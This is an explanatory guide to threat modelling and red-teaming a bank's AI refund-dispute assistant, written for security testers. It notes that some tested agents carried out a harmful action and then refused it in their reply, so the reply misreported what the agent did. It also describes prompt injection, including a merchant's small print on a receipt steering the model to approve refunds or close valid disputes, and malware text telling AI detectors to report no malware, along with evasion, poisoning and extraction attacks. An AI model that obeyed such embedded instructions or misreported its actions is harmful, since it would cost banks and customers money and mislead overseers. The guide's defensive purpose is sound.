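In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to define each agent's permitted actions, prepare shutdown policies, and use AI systems as attackers only where an action outside the limits could not harm critical systems. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the federal government's current term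 for AI.) The practices also make senior leaders responsible for deciding whether the risk is low enough to start. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices can also apply to companies that only deploy agents. A bank testing a $200 refund tool can use a much shorter set of practices.

### The fields of a threat model

A threat model has an entry for each kind of attacker. Each entry should state the outcome the attacker wants, such as collecting $5,000. A goal such as "compromise the model" is too vague to test.

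Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system, and access is what the attacker can interact with. An attacker may have much of one and little of the other. A former employee may know the system prompt word for word but have no more access than any other customer. A merchant can get text to the assistant without knowing which bank's assistant will read it.

The query budget is the number of attempts an attacker can make before running out of money, accounts or time, or being noticed. If the bank accepts five disputes per account each month, a person with one account gets five attempts, and a fraudster with 20 stolen accounts gets 100. A trick that works once in 50 tries would earn the fraudster about two refunds a month, but the person with one account would average one every ten months. A control on new accounts may therefore prevent more fraud than a small improvement in the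 model.

Attackers' skill has become harder to estimate. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The gap is small because AI can now do much of the technical work. These attackers all used one company's models and got caught, so they may not be typical. Still, there is no longer good reason to drop an attack path because it seems too technical for an ordinary fraudster. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know every published trick.

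For cost, Nagaraj and Lee's measure will do, and a rough figure is enough if it shows whether the attack pays.

### Three published schemes and their gaps

Testers need not invent their own vocabulary. For goals and classes of attack, the usual reference is NIST AI 100-2, whose 2025 edition is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It has four kinds of goal:

- Availability: the attacker stops other people from using the system, perhaps by flooding the dispute assistant with messages that take a long time to process.
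- Integrity: the attacker makes the system produce the result the attacker wants, such as an undeserved refund.
- Privacy: the attacker obtains restricted information, such as another customer's receipts or the system prompt.
- Misuse: the attacker gets round restrictions on what a generative model may produce. Someone might use the bank's assistant to write a convincing scam letter.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative models, they cover poisoning, direct prompting by the user, and indirect prompt injection. They also classify attackers by what they control. The merchant in the dispute example has what they call resource control, the ability to change material that the model will read, so the merchant can attack without sending the assistant a message.

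Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out conventional attacks on the computers that run a model, faults that cause harm without an attacker, and any view on how much risk is acceptable. A tester who used only their list would have no heading for a direct call to the refund tool. On November 9, NIST published a draft successor that focuses on agents and gives them their own index of attacks (NIST, 2026). The draft is open for comment until December 18, so for now a threat model should state which edition it follows.

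MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, is more detailed. It lists the tactics of people who attack AI systems, which are the stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and the techniques they use at each stage. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which reproduces an ATLAS entry, describes people who use an agent to reach tools that they could not reach themselves, as a customer does by talking the assistant into a refund. Another entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers planting a document where an agent's tools will find it, as a dishonest employee could do in the policy store. *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* would apply to a tampered-with receipt reader.

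The catalogue grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that updates would now come monthly. Users can filter techniques by maturity, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the strength of the evidence for a technique's use. The lowest level, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked in research. The filter helps a tester with little time, but a tester who excludes "feasible" techniques may miss one that a fraudster is the first to use in a real attack.

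ATLAS covers only some of what a thief might do to a bank. MITRE catalogues conventional intrusions separately in ATT&CK, and fraud in the Fight Fraud Framework. ATT&CK lists 227 techniques against company systems, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS lists only what adversaries do, so it leaves out customers who cause harm by accident. It also does not show which technique would cost a particular bank the most.

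Bullwinkel and colleagues set out Microsoft's scheme for describing one attack from start to finish. It has five parts: system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. For the dispute assistant, the system runs from the upload form to the payment, and the actor is a customer with a forged receipt. The technique is indirect prompt injection followed by a tool call. The weakness is that the refund tool pays any properly formed request from the language model, and the impact is a loss of $200 per claim.

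Separating technique from weakness helps when the fault lies outside the model. In one test, Microsoft's testers uploaded a crafted video file to a video-processing service built around generative AI. The file exploited outdated video software and could give an attacker access to the service's internal network. The developers updated and isolated that software and did not need to change the model.

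The actor in Microsoft's scheme can be an honest user, which fills a gap in NIST AI 100-2 and ATLAS. But the scheme has no separate place for knowledge, query budget or cost, so it does not help the owner decide which attack to test first. The three schemes are easy to combine. Microsoft's five parts can serve as the outline, with technique names from ATLAS, goals and access from NIST, and an added column for cost.

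### How much to tell the testers

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and uses it as anyone else would. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Testers use the same terms to describe how much information the system's owner gives them.

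A black-box tester of the dispute assistant would get an ordinary customer account. If the tester collects an undeserved refund, the bank knows that a real customer would have enough access to do the same. The bank learns rather little from a failed attempt, however. A tester with ten working days might spend six of them discovering the $200 limit and the kinds of receipt that the assistant accepts, leaving only four for attacks. A fraudster can take all year, or buy the same information from someone who already has it.

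A grey-box tester might also receive the system prompt, the list of tools, the fraud cutoff and the logs, and could use all ten days for attacks. The logs show near misses, such as when an attack makes the language model request an improper refund but the refund tool blocks it. A customer would see the same polite rejection in that case as when the attack had no effect on the model.

White-box access to the fraud model lets a tester calculate which changes to a claim lower its score most. The tester can also sometimes rule out an attack by reading the refund tool's code. If the code rejects every request above $200, no wording in a receipt will get a $250 refund through it. White-box testing is the most thorough approach, but it can reveal weaknesses that no outsider could find or use, so the tester should repeat each successful attack from an ordinary customer account.

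The bank cannot give anyone white-box access to the rented language model, because the supplier keeps its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Testers can still do useful work without the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's weights, and sometimes better. Vassilev and colleagues note that hostile strings calculated on a freely downloadable model can also work on a closed one. An attacker can also use repeated queries to build an imitation of a model and then study the imitation, which is called model extraction.

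Most tests of such an assistant work best when testers have plenty of information but can attack only by the routes open to the actor they are imitating. A tester playing the merchant, for example, could read the logs but change only the receipt. The bank owns the fraud model and the refund tool, so it can let testers inspect both fully.

### The dispute assistant's threat model

Five actors are enough to show the method. The figures are invented and describe a bad month.

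| Actor | Goal | Knowledge | Access and query budget | Skill and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Refunds for purchases that never took place | The $200 limit and replies to earlier claims | Messages and receipts; 500 claims through stolen accounts | Can copy a published trick; $30 a claim |
| Merchant who writes the receipt | Keep money that customers are right to dispute | That banks use software to read receipts | Text on its own receipts, 400 of which reach the assistant | Can edit a receipt template; $20,000, mostly the risk of losing card payments |
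| Supplier's employee, or someone who has broken in | Copy customers' data | The receipt reader in detail, the bank hardly at all | One update, which reaches all 10,000 disputes | Expert; $200,000 |
| Insider who edits policy documents | Refunds for friends | Policies, system prompt and alarms | The policy store; friends file 300 claims | Little technical skill; $40,000, mostly the risk of dismissal and prison |
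| Honest customer | A refund that is due | Nothing about the design | The dispute form, perhaps sent twice | None |

A threat model that lists only dishonest users would miss an attack by a merchant who never talks to the assistant. For example, a hotel could write in small print on its receipt, for the language model to read, that the guest has withdrawn the complaint. When an honest guest uploads the receipt, the complaint is refused.

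Ranking the paths requires an estimate of the harm and of what the attacker would have left after costs.

| Rank | Path | Weakness | Harm in a month | Attacker's cost | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer hides instructions in receipts and collects 500 refunds of $200 | Nothing caps refunds across accounts | $100,000 | $15,000 | $85,000 |
| 2 | Merchant's small print closes 400 valid disputes of $150 | Nobody reviews refusals | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
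| 3 | Supplier's update copies the contents of 10,000 disputes | The receipt reader can send data anywhere | Loss of private data | $200,000 | Unknown |
| 4 | Insider's edit wins friends 300 refunds of $200 | One person can change a policy alone | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | Honest customers send the form twice, and the tool pays 100 claims of $150 again | The tool does not look for earlier refunds | $15,000 | None | None |

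Net gain determines most of the order, but ranking the supplier and the honest customer takes judgement. Nobody knows what the stolen data would fetch, and the bank could never get it back, so the supplier's path ranks above the insider's despite its cost. OWASP similarly warns against dismissing severe outcomes because they are rare. The honest customer's path comes last because the loss is small, but a tester can check it in a few minutes by sending the form twice, and might as well do so on the first morning. A dishonest customer who notices the double payment could also exploit it at no cost.

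A single control can change the ranking. If better checks on new accounts raised the cost of a false claim from $30 to $190, the 500 claims would cost the fraudster $95,000 and leave only $5,000, so the merchant's path would rank first. The owner and testers should review the table whenever the bank changes a control.

### How scoping goes wrong

Testers can easily make the mistake of testing only the language model's endpoint, the address to which software sends prompts, and leaving out everything that happens next. Suppose a testing company sends 2,000 hostile prompts to the endpoint and gets the model to agree to an improper refund in 12 cases. The company reports that the model resisted 99.4% of attacks, but nobody had connected the refund tool, so no money could have moved. The 12 failures may be harmless if the tool checks each claim. Otherwise, each may let a thief take $200, and the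 thief could repeat the attack. The test also included no receipts, so it did not cover attacks by the merchant.

Less obvious mistakes can spoil a test that looks complete. A tester may paste hostile text directly into the prompt when a real attacker would have to upload it. If the receipt reader drops small grey print, the pasted attack succeeds where the uploaded one would fail. OWASP recommends putting the hostile document through the real process and confirming that it reaches the model before checking whether the model follows its instructions. The wrong permissions can instead hide a weakness. If the test account cannot issue refunds, every attempt to obtain one fails, and the assistant appears secure.

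A reviewer who was not present can find most of these faults from the paperwork. The quickest way is to trace the path of each loss the owner ruled out on the diagram, checking every component for evidence that an attack got that far or that something stopped it. The recorded versions and permissions should match those of the live system. Every actor in the threat model should have at least one test or a written reason for having none.

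OWASP divides an agent test into four layers: the language model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and messages between agents. The endpoint test covers only the first. The dispute assistant has a single agent, so the reviewer can accept a blank for messages between agents, but not for tool execution. OWASP treats untested areas as findings. A report that lists no untested areas is suspect, since few tests have the time or permission to cover everything.

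A reviewer with time for only one request should ask for the refund tool's log for the dates of the test. It should list the testers' requests, with amounts and outcomes. If it is empty, either no attack reached the tool or the tool was never connected, and the testers should be able to say which.

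## Testing predictive models inside a system

Once the owner has agreed the scope and threat model, the fraud score is a good place to start testing the dispute assistant, because testers can inspect it fully and repeat any result. Attackers have four main ways to abuse a predictive model. They can alter an input so that the model misjudges it (evasion), tamper with the data it learns from (poisoning), build a copy of it (extraction) or work out whose records are in its training data (training-data inference).

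For each, the bank needs to know whether an outsider could do it through the upload form and gain from it.

### Evasion

A tester with full access to the model can use the gradient to find the most useful changes to an input. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each input field, showing how fast the score changes as that field changes.

Suppose a bank automatically refunds claims that score below 0.30, and a fraudulent $200 claim scores 0.38. The gradient shows that the score falls by 0.001 for every dollar taken off the claim and by 0.005 for every extra day between the purchase and the claim. Asking for $160 and waiting ten more days should therefore lower the score by 0.04 + 0.05, to 0.29. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the tester scores the altered claim, recalculates the gradient and adjusts again if necessary. Along with the result, the tester should report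 what the fraudster had to give up, in this case $40 and ten days.

Many fraud models consist of decision trees, whose scores change in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search for an evasive input. Testers instead use trial and error, changing a field and keeping the change if the score falls. They need to see only the score to do this. An attacker who can see only whether the bank made the payment needs more attempts, and one who sees neither has to guess or practise on a copy of the model.

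For the dispute assistant, a low score counts as a success only if the claim is then paid.

### What an altered input has to survive

Researchers often test evasion by editing the row of numbers the predictive model receives, but a customer's changes have to pass through the receipt reader and the language model first. A faint pattern of altered pixels may disappear when the bank's software shrinks the picture. An attack program might well produce an amount of $159.997, which is rounded to $160.

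An object altered to fool a model must also keep working for the attacker. Malware must still run, and a phishing page, which imitates a company's website to collect passwords, must still convince the person who sees it. A forged receipt must show a believable purchase, because a clerk may read it later. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) accepts gradient attacks on features calculated from a file, provided the attacker can then build a real file with those features.

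Suppose testers alter 200 fraudulent claims and feed them directly to the fraud model, which scores 120 below 0.30. When the testers upload the same claims as receipts, 70 still score below 0.30, and the assistant refunds 40. The success rate is 60% against the model and 20% against the system. A report should give both figures and identify which components stopped the 80 claims that scored below 0.30 in the direct test but were not refunded, because the bank may later replace those components.

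Attackers can sometimes evade a model by exploiting the steps that run before it. Many phishing detectors judge a web page from a screenshot. In *I can’t recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues delay a page's logos so that the detector takes its screenshot before they appear, while the victim, who looks at the page for longer, still sees them. Training the image model on more logos would not help, since the screenshot does not contain any.

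### How the surrounding software helps

An attacker searching for a weakness needs feedback, and ordinary software often supplies it. Even a yes or no can reveal a lot, and a refusal that gives "merchant not recognised" as the reason shows the attacker which field to change.

Suppose a customer knows only that the assistant's limit for automatic refunds is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,023. The assistant either refunds a claim immediately or says that a person will review it. If the customer always claims the amount halfway between the largest known to be refunded automatically and the smallest known to need review, each answer halves the number of possible limits. There are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible limits at the start, so ten answers are enough to find the right one.

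With the real limit of $200, the ten claims would be for $512, $256, $128, $192, $224, $208, $200, $204, $202 and $201. The assistant pays the claims for $128, $192 and $200 and refers the rest, so the limit must be $200. At five disputes per account each month, two accounts can make all ten claims in a month and collect $520 in refunds.

Doubling the range of possible limits adds only one question, so keeping the limit secret gives little protection when each answer reliably shows whether a claim is over it. If the bank also referred a random tenth of the claims under the limit to a person, a referral would no longer prove that a claim was over the limit, and the customer would have to repeat some questions. Testers should record how many answers an outsider can collect before the bank blocks the account.

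Testers can learn more from a system's logs than from its answers. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue of attack techniques, describes a 2019 case in which researchers at Skylight Cyber turned on detailed logging in Cylance's antivirus software and saw how it scored files. They discovered a second model whose favourable results overrode those of the main model. They got this second model to approve malware by adding features of harmless files to it. A robustness test of the main model would have missed this weakness.

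### What phishers did to a commercial detector

Academic research on evasion relies heavily on gradients, but criminals may not use them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in the logs of a security company's phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers, which detect features such as company logos and login forms. When the combined score is uncertain, a human analyst examines the page.

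The researchers limited their study to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers independently inspected about 4,600 of the screenshots, met to settle differences, and stopped when they had found 100 pages that somebody might have altered to fool the detector. The rest of the screenshots they inspected were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

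| Method | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one method. Anyone with an image editor could use most of these methods, and phishers have used similar ones for decades against software that reads text from pictures.

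Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that some attackers used gradients, since only the attacker could confirm how a page was made. Their sample also leaves out pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, which would include the most successful evasions. The study is good evidence that simple methods are common, but it cannot show how often sophisticated ones succeed.

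According to MITRE's entry on the case, the altered logos got past the model that looks for imitated brands, but other components of the detector still flagged the pages. A phishing page must also deceive the person who sees it. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages fooled most of the participants, while others were easy to spot. A badly blurred logo, for example, may get past the software but make the reader suspicious.

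Facebook's defence against spam, another of the cases that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for abnormal behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content of posts, and it is the layer that most research papers attack. A spammer who sent the content classifier thousands of trial posts would probably be caught by the first layer, and blocked spammers do not learn which layer stopped them. A tester with direct access to the classifier bypasses the first three layers.

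### Counting an attacker's effort

Testers usually measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it takes. A 2021 contest, also analysed by Apruzzese and colleagues, shows why this can mislead. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

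The first team used the fewest queries, but it had two members and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because it waited to see how others were doing. One person working alone made the 608 queries and finished on day 12. The team that made 9,982 queries had probably automated its work and spent little human effort on it.

Which attack takes the least effort depends on the target. The dispute assistant accepts few claims per account, so 9,982 attempts would be impractical and careful manual work would be worthwhile. A spam filter that anyone can email suits automated attacks. Testers should therefore record the hours and expertise each attack requires, as well as the number of queries.

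### Two frauds in which the faces matched

Two of the most costly cases in ATLAS involve face recognition, and in both the attackers supplied faces that did match. In the first, which began in China in 2018, two people bought identity details and high-quality face photographs on an online black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, then used modified phones to send the videos to a Shanghai tax office's face recognition service in place of the camera picture. Once they had access to the tax system, they sent invoices through a shell company and collected $77 million, according to MITRE.

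The second was a fraud against California's unemployment office in 2020 and 2021. A man obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. The identity service ID.me compared each licence with a selfie in which he wore the same wig. He filed at least 180 claims, and the state approved dozens and paid him at least $3.4 million.

The Shanghai service needed proof that the video came from a live camera, and ID.me needed proof that the licence was genuine. A more accurate face-matching model would not have prevented either fraud, so testers of such a service should try to replace the camera feed and submit a forged document even if the model has a very low error rate. ATLAS also describes ProKYC, a tool on sale by October 2024 that spares criminals from assembling the equipment themselves. It produces fake identity documents and matching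 selfie videos for opening accounts at financial companies.

### More recent field evidence

Later studies still find that ordinary evasions work. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the companies' security layers. The study cannot provide an evasion rate, because it includes only messages that a recipient recognised as phishing.

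Some deployed defences miss so many ordinary attacks that attackers have little reason to craft adversarial ones. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* found that Chrome's built-in protection detected only 14% of phishing sites, and blocked only 10% of those with a login form within the first hour.

In June 2025, Check Point Research found a malware prototype that contained instructions for any language model examining it to report no malware. The instructions did not work on the models that Check Point tried, but they show that someone was already writing malware with AI detectors in mind.

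Network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic, give attackers even less information. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), outsiders can neither see such a model's gradients nor query it freely, and the most practical attack is to make simple changes that need no knowledge of the model.

### Poisoning

Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model every month on past claims, and records a claim as genuine if no investigator objects. In the training data, 40 claims involve a certain type of merchant and contain a certain phrase, and 20 of them were fraudulent. An accurate model would score such claims at about 0.50, and the bank would refuse them.

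A fraudster now files 160 claims of the same kind for $5 each, too small for anyone to investigate. The data then contains 200 such claims, still with 20 known frauds, and the retrained model scores them at about 0.10. Each claim costs $30 to file, so the 160 claims cost $4,800 and bring in $800 in refunds. If every later $200 claim succeeds and also costs $30 to file, the fraudster recovers the remaining $4,000 with the 24th. The plan may fail if the model also uses the claim amount, because it could learn that only the $5 claims are safe.

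To poison the model, an attacker needs a way to get false records into the training data and some idea of when the bank retrains. The team tests this on a copy of the system by entering false records the same way a customer would, letting the copy label them as usual and retraining the model. The team should also retrain a copy of the model without the false records, because retraining alone can change the scores. The attack succeeds if the poisoned model passes the bank's normal release checks and the assistant then pays claims that it would otherwise have refused.

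Attackers can also poison a model by breaking into the place where its training data is stored. In 2020 a faulty setting let an outside researcher register an account on a private code repository belonging to Clearview AI, a face recognition company. The repository contained keys to the company's cloud storage. Nobody is known to have poisoned the model, but MITRE notes that access to the training data would have made it possible. Harguess and Ward recommend scanning training data for anomalies, using signatures or hashes to detect changes to model files, and checking who can retrain the model.

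Poisoning by outsiders is hard to confirm. McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family and traced them to many near-identical files on VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Somebody had used a program to produce the files, some of which would not run. ATLAS classifies this as poisoning, though its account does not identify who did it or show that any detector became worse.

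Companies often use a second model to detect drift, meaning changes in the data that make the first model unreliable. This drift detector needs its own tests. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that evasion and poisoning affect drift detectors differently from the malware classifiers used alongside them. A bank that relies on a drift detector to catch poisoning, for example, should include the detector in its tests.

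### Extraction

An attacker can copy a model by training a new one on the original's outputs. Even an imperfect copy can be useful. Someone with a good copy of the bank's fraud-scoring model could test 10,000 versions of a claim offline and submit only the best five, so the bank's limit on disputes would offer much less protection.

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers, which mail programs normally hide. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and used them to train a neural network to copy the filter. Using the copy, they found that words such as "calculation" and "asset" improved a message's score and that "unsub" worsened it. They then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through. Proofpoint could have made the attack much harder by removing the scores from the headers,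 without changing the model.

An attacker can also build a useful copy of a model with less feedback. Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors, which ran on its servers. They reverse-engineered the software on customers' computers that prepared the detector's inputs, and learned which properties of a file the detector used. They then used a copy of the detector to design altered malware, most of which evaded the original.

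A tester should work within the query budget from the threat model. A fraudster with 20 accounts and five disputes a month on each would need ten months to collect 1,000 answers from the dispute assistant, whereas Silent Break's researchers could send as many emails as they liked. The tester then measures how often the copy and the original agree on new claims, particularly those scoring near 0.30. Stealing the model may itself cause harm if the bank sells it or regards it as a trade secret. Otherwise, the attack matters if claims prepared using the copy win refunds from the real assistant.

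### Inference about training data

The best-known attack of this kind is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models often fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones, so an unusually confident score can suggest that the record was used in training. The attacker generally needs the person's record, or a good guess at it, and a way to see the model's score. Learning that someone's record was in a fraud model's training data may reveal little about them, unless that data contains only confirmed fraudsters.

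For a test, the team takes 1,000 records that the developers used for training and 1,000 similar ones that they did not. Suppose a rule based on the scores flags 300 of the first group and 100 of the second as training records. Three-quarters of the flagged records are then training records, but that share depends on the two groups being the same size. If an attacker checked 100,000 people of whom only 1,000 were in the training data, the same rule would flag 300 of those 1,000 and 9,900 of the others, so only about 3% of the people it flagged would have been in the data.

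The attack can still do harm, because the attacker may already have good reason to suspect one person, or the rule may produce near-certain guesses for a few records. Testers should look at the most confident guesses separately. They should also repeat the attack from a customer account. The dispute assistant never shows its fraud score, so an attack that depends on differences in the third decimal place would fail there unless the score leaks elsewhere. The attack succeeds against the system if the customer learns something about a real person that the bank should have kept private.

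### Gradient tests or imitation

Gradient tests measure how fragile a component is, and another tester can repeat the measurement. Suppose a validator runs the same attack, with the same limits, on 1,000 known frauds before and after a model update. If the attack gets 300 past the old model and 450 past the new one, the update has made the model easier to fool.

Attacks can be compared fairly only under identical settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had compared gradient attacks using different settings and different numbers of calls to the model, which can make one attack look better than another when it isn't. A low success rate may also mean only that the attack was unsuitable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defences and bypassed seven that had disrupted the gradient without removing the underlying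 weakness. If a random search does better than the gradient attack, the defence may have this flaw.

Real attackers might find the same weaknesses more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that criminals may use fuzzing (trying large numbers of altered inputs) instead of gradients, but assumes they would otherwise search in much the same way, by choosing changes at random and keeping the best. If so, a gradient test shows in advance what a patient attacker could find, provided the system allows enough attempts.

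Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue, however, that most real applications may not immediately need robust models, because the current methods for making them are expensive and reduce accuracy, while other design choices could remove the risk. For the dispute assistant, capping refunds across accounts might protect more money than making the fraud score more robust.

Imitating real attackers shows which weaknesses they are likely to exploit, but the result depends heavily on the tester's skill and on how much the bank knows about its attackers. The evidence about criminals' habits is also getting old. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the main expense was engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks without an obvious signature, rather than calculating an evasive input. AI can now write much of that software, so attacks that were uneconomic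 in 2022 may now be profitable.

A tester with ten days to test the fraud score could reasonably spend one or two on an automated search of the model and keep the result as a baseline for the next version. The tester would spend the remaining days on forged receipts, probing for limits, and claims spread across accounts, starting with whatever is easiest to try. If a blurred receipt is enough to get a refund, the bank should fix that before paying anyone to calculate a subtler attack.

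## Testing systems built on language models and agents

A sentence in the small print of a forged receipt may lead to a refund even though it has no effect on the fraud score. The fraud model receives only fields such as merchant, date and amount, but the language model also reads the small print and may act on it.

### Why text on a receipt can work as an instruction

For each dispute, the bank's software joins the system prompt, the policy passages, the customer's message and the text of the receipts into one long text, which the language model then continues. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are only more text. Suppliers train their models to give the system prompt priority, which makes obedience to it likely but not guaranteed. The model also can't ignore the receipts, because it needs them to judge the claim.

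*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agent hijacking as a new form of an old problem. Many early websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models don't allow this separation, because they operate directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*).

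An attacker only needs to get a sentence into something the system will read. If the model follows it and calls a tool, the surrounding code carries out the request with the bank's permissions, which the attacker does not have.

Private data is exposed in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given both private information and untrusted text will reveal the private information. If the dispute assistant's retrieval step can fetch other customers' cases, a tester should try to make the assistant include one in a reply.

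### From a merchant's receipt to a refund

Suppose a small online shop is working with a dishonest cardholder. The bank pays refunds of up to $200 from its own money, because recovering such small sums from merchants costs too much. The cardholder "buys" something from the shop for $180, then disputes the charge. If the bank refunds the $180, the shop still keeps the payment, and the pair have made $180, less card fees.

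Under the bank's policy, the assistant would normally refuse the claim. But the shop has added a note in small grey print to its receipt, addressed to any software that reads it, that presents the refund as already approved. The attack then takes seven steps, and the bank could stop it at any of them.

| Step | What happens | A control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cardholder uploads the receipt | The bank allows automatic refunds only for purchases from established merchants |
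| 2 | The receipt reader turns the picture into text, small print included | The reader passes on only merchant, date and amount |
| 3 | The software adds this text to what the language model reads | A filter looks for instructions in receipts |
| 4 | The language model follows the small print | The supplier has trained the model to disregard instructions in documents |
| 5 | The language model sends a false merchant and date to the fraud model, which returns 0.12 | The software takes both from the bank's own payment record |
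| 6 | The language model asks the refund tool for $180 | The tool pays only if separate code finds that the claim meets the refund policy |
| 7 | The bank credits the account | The bank holds the payment for a day and looks for other disputes about the same shop |

The controls at steps 3 and 4 usually depend on a learned component recognising hostile text, so they will sometimes fail. Those at steps 5 and 6 still work after the small print has misled the language model. The control at step 2 is nearly as reliable, but a shop can choose its own trading name, so the bank should check that field against its list of merchants. Limiting the reader to three fields also drops text the assistant may need, such as the cancellation terms when an honest guest disputes a cancellation fee.

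If a tester uploads 50 such receipts and the filter stops them all, the tester learns nothing about the later controls. The bank should let the tester turn off the filter on the test copy and upload the same receipts again.

### The parts of a good test

AgentDojo, built mainly at ETH Zurich, is a good model for such tests. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with working tools and invented data. Every test combines a legitimate task with an attack on it, and this design is easy to apply to the dispute assistant.

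| Part of the test | Example from AgentDojo's bank | Example for the dispute assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate task | A user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file | A guest disputes a duplicate hotel charge of $150 |
| Attacker's goal | Send as much money as possible to the attacker | Get the guest's dispute closed |
| Where the attacker's text enters | A file that the agent opens | Small print on the hotel's receipt |
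| Evidence of success | The simulated accounts show the transfer | The case record shows the dispute as withdrawn |

For the dishonest shop, the evidence would be a $180 credit in the refund ledger.

AgentDojo pairs each legitimate task with each attacker's goal in the same setting. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of pairs at more than 900. A bank could combine 20 typical disputes with five attackers' goals to get 100 tests. Debenedetti and colleagues also recorded which tool calls each task requires, so that testers could plant the hostile text where the agent would read it.

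Ordinary code checks the state of the simulated accounts, inboxes and files after each run to decide whether the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

An agent's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents built with two common toolkits, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply. A tester who read only the replies would have recorded these runs as successful defences.

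An attack can also fail because the agent is not competent enough to carry it out. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often could not complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete it then, its failure under attack is weak evidence that it is secure.

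DTap extends this design to 14 fields of work and more than 50 simulated services, including copies of PayPal and Gmail that testers can reset to an exact starting state. It has 3,876 attack tasks, each with its own check on the outcome. Testers can plant text in emails and documents. They can also tamper with the descriptions of an agent's tools or with its "skills", which are packaged instructions it loads for a particular kind of job.

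Attacks through tools and skills worked more often than attacks through ordinary content. Testing the dispute assistant therefore means testing the description that comes with the supplier's receipt reader as well as the receipts. Agents were harder to hijack in financial settings, where they often ignored even obvious injections, than in email and messaging. Overall, hostile text from third parties succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's toolkit and more than 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most resistant agent. Chen and colleagues had first refined the attacks against another agent, so these rates are for strong attacks rather than typical ones.

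Chen and colleagues also criticise AgentDojo as unrealistic because, in their view, it merely adds instructions to the end of a tool's output. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* instead describes AgentDojo as placing the instructions inside realistic emails and files. A bank can avoid unrealistic tests by starting from real receipts with the customers' details removed.

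### The US government's hijacking experiment

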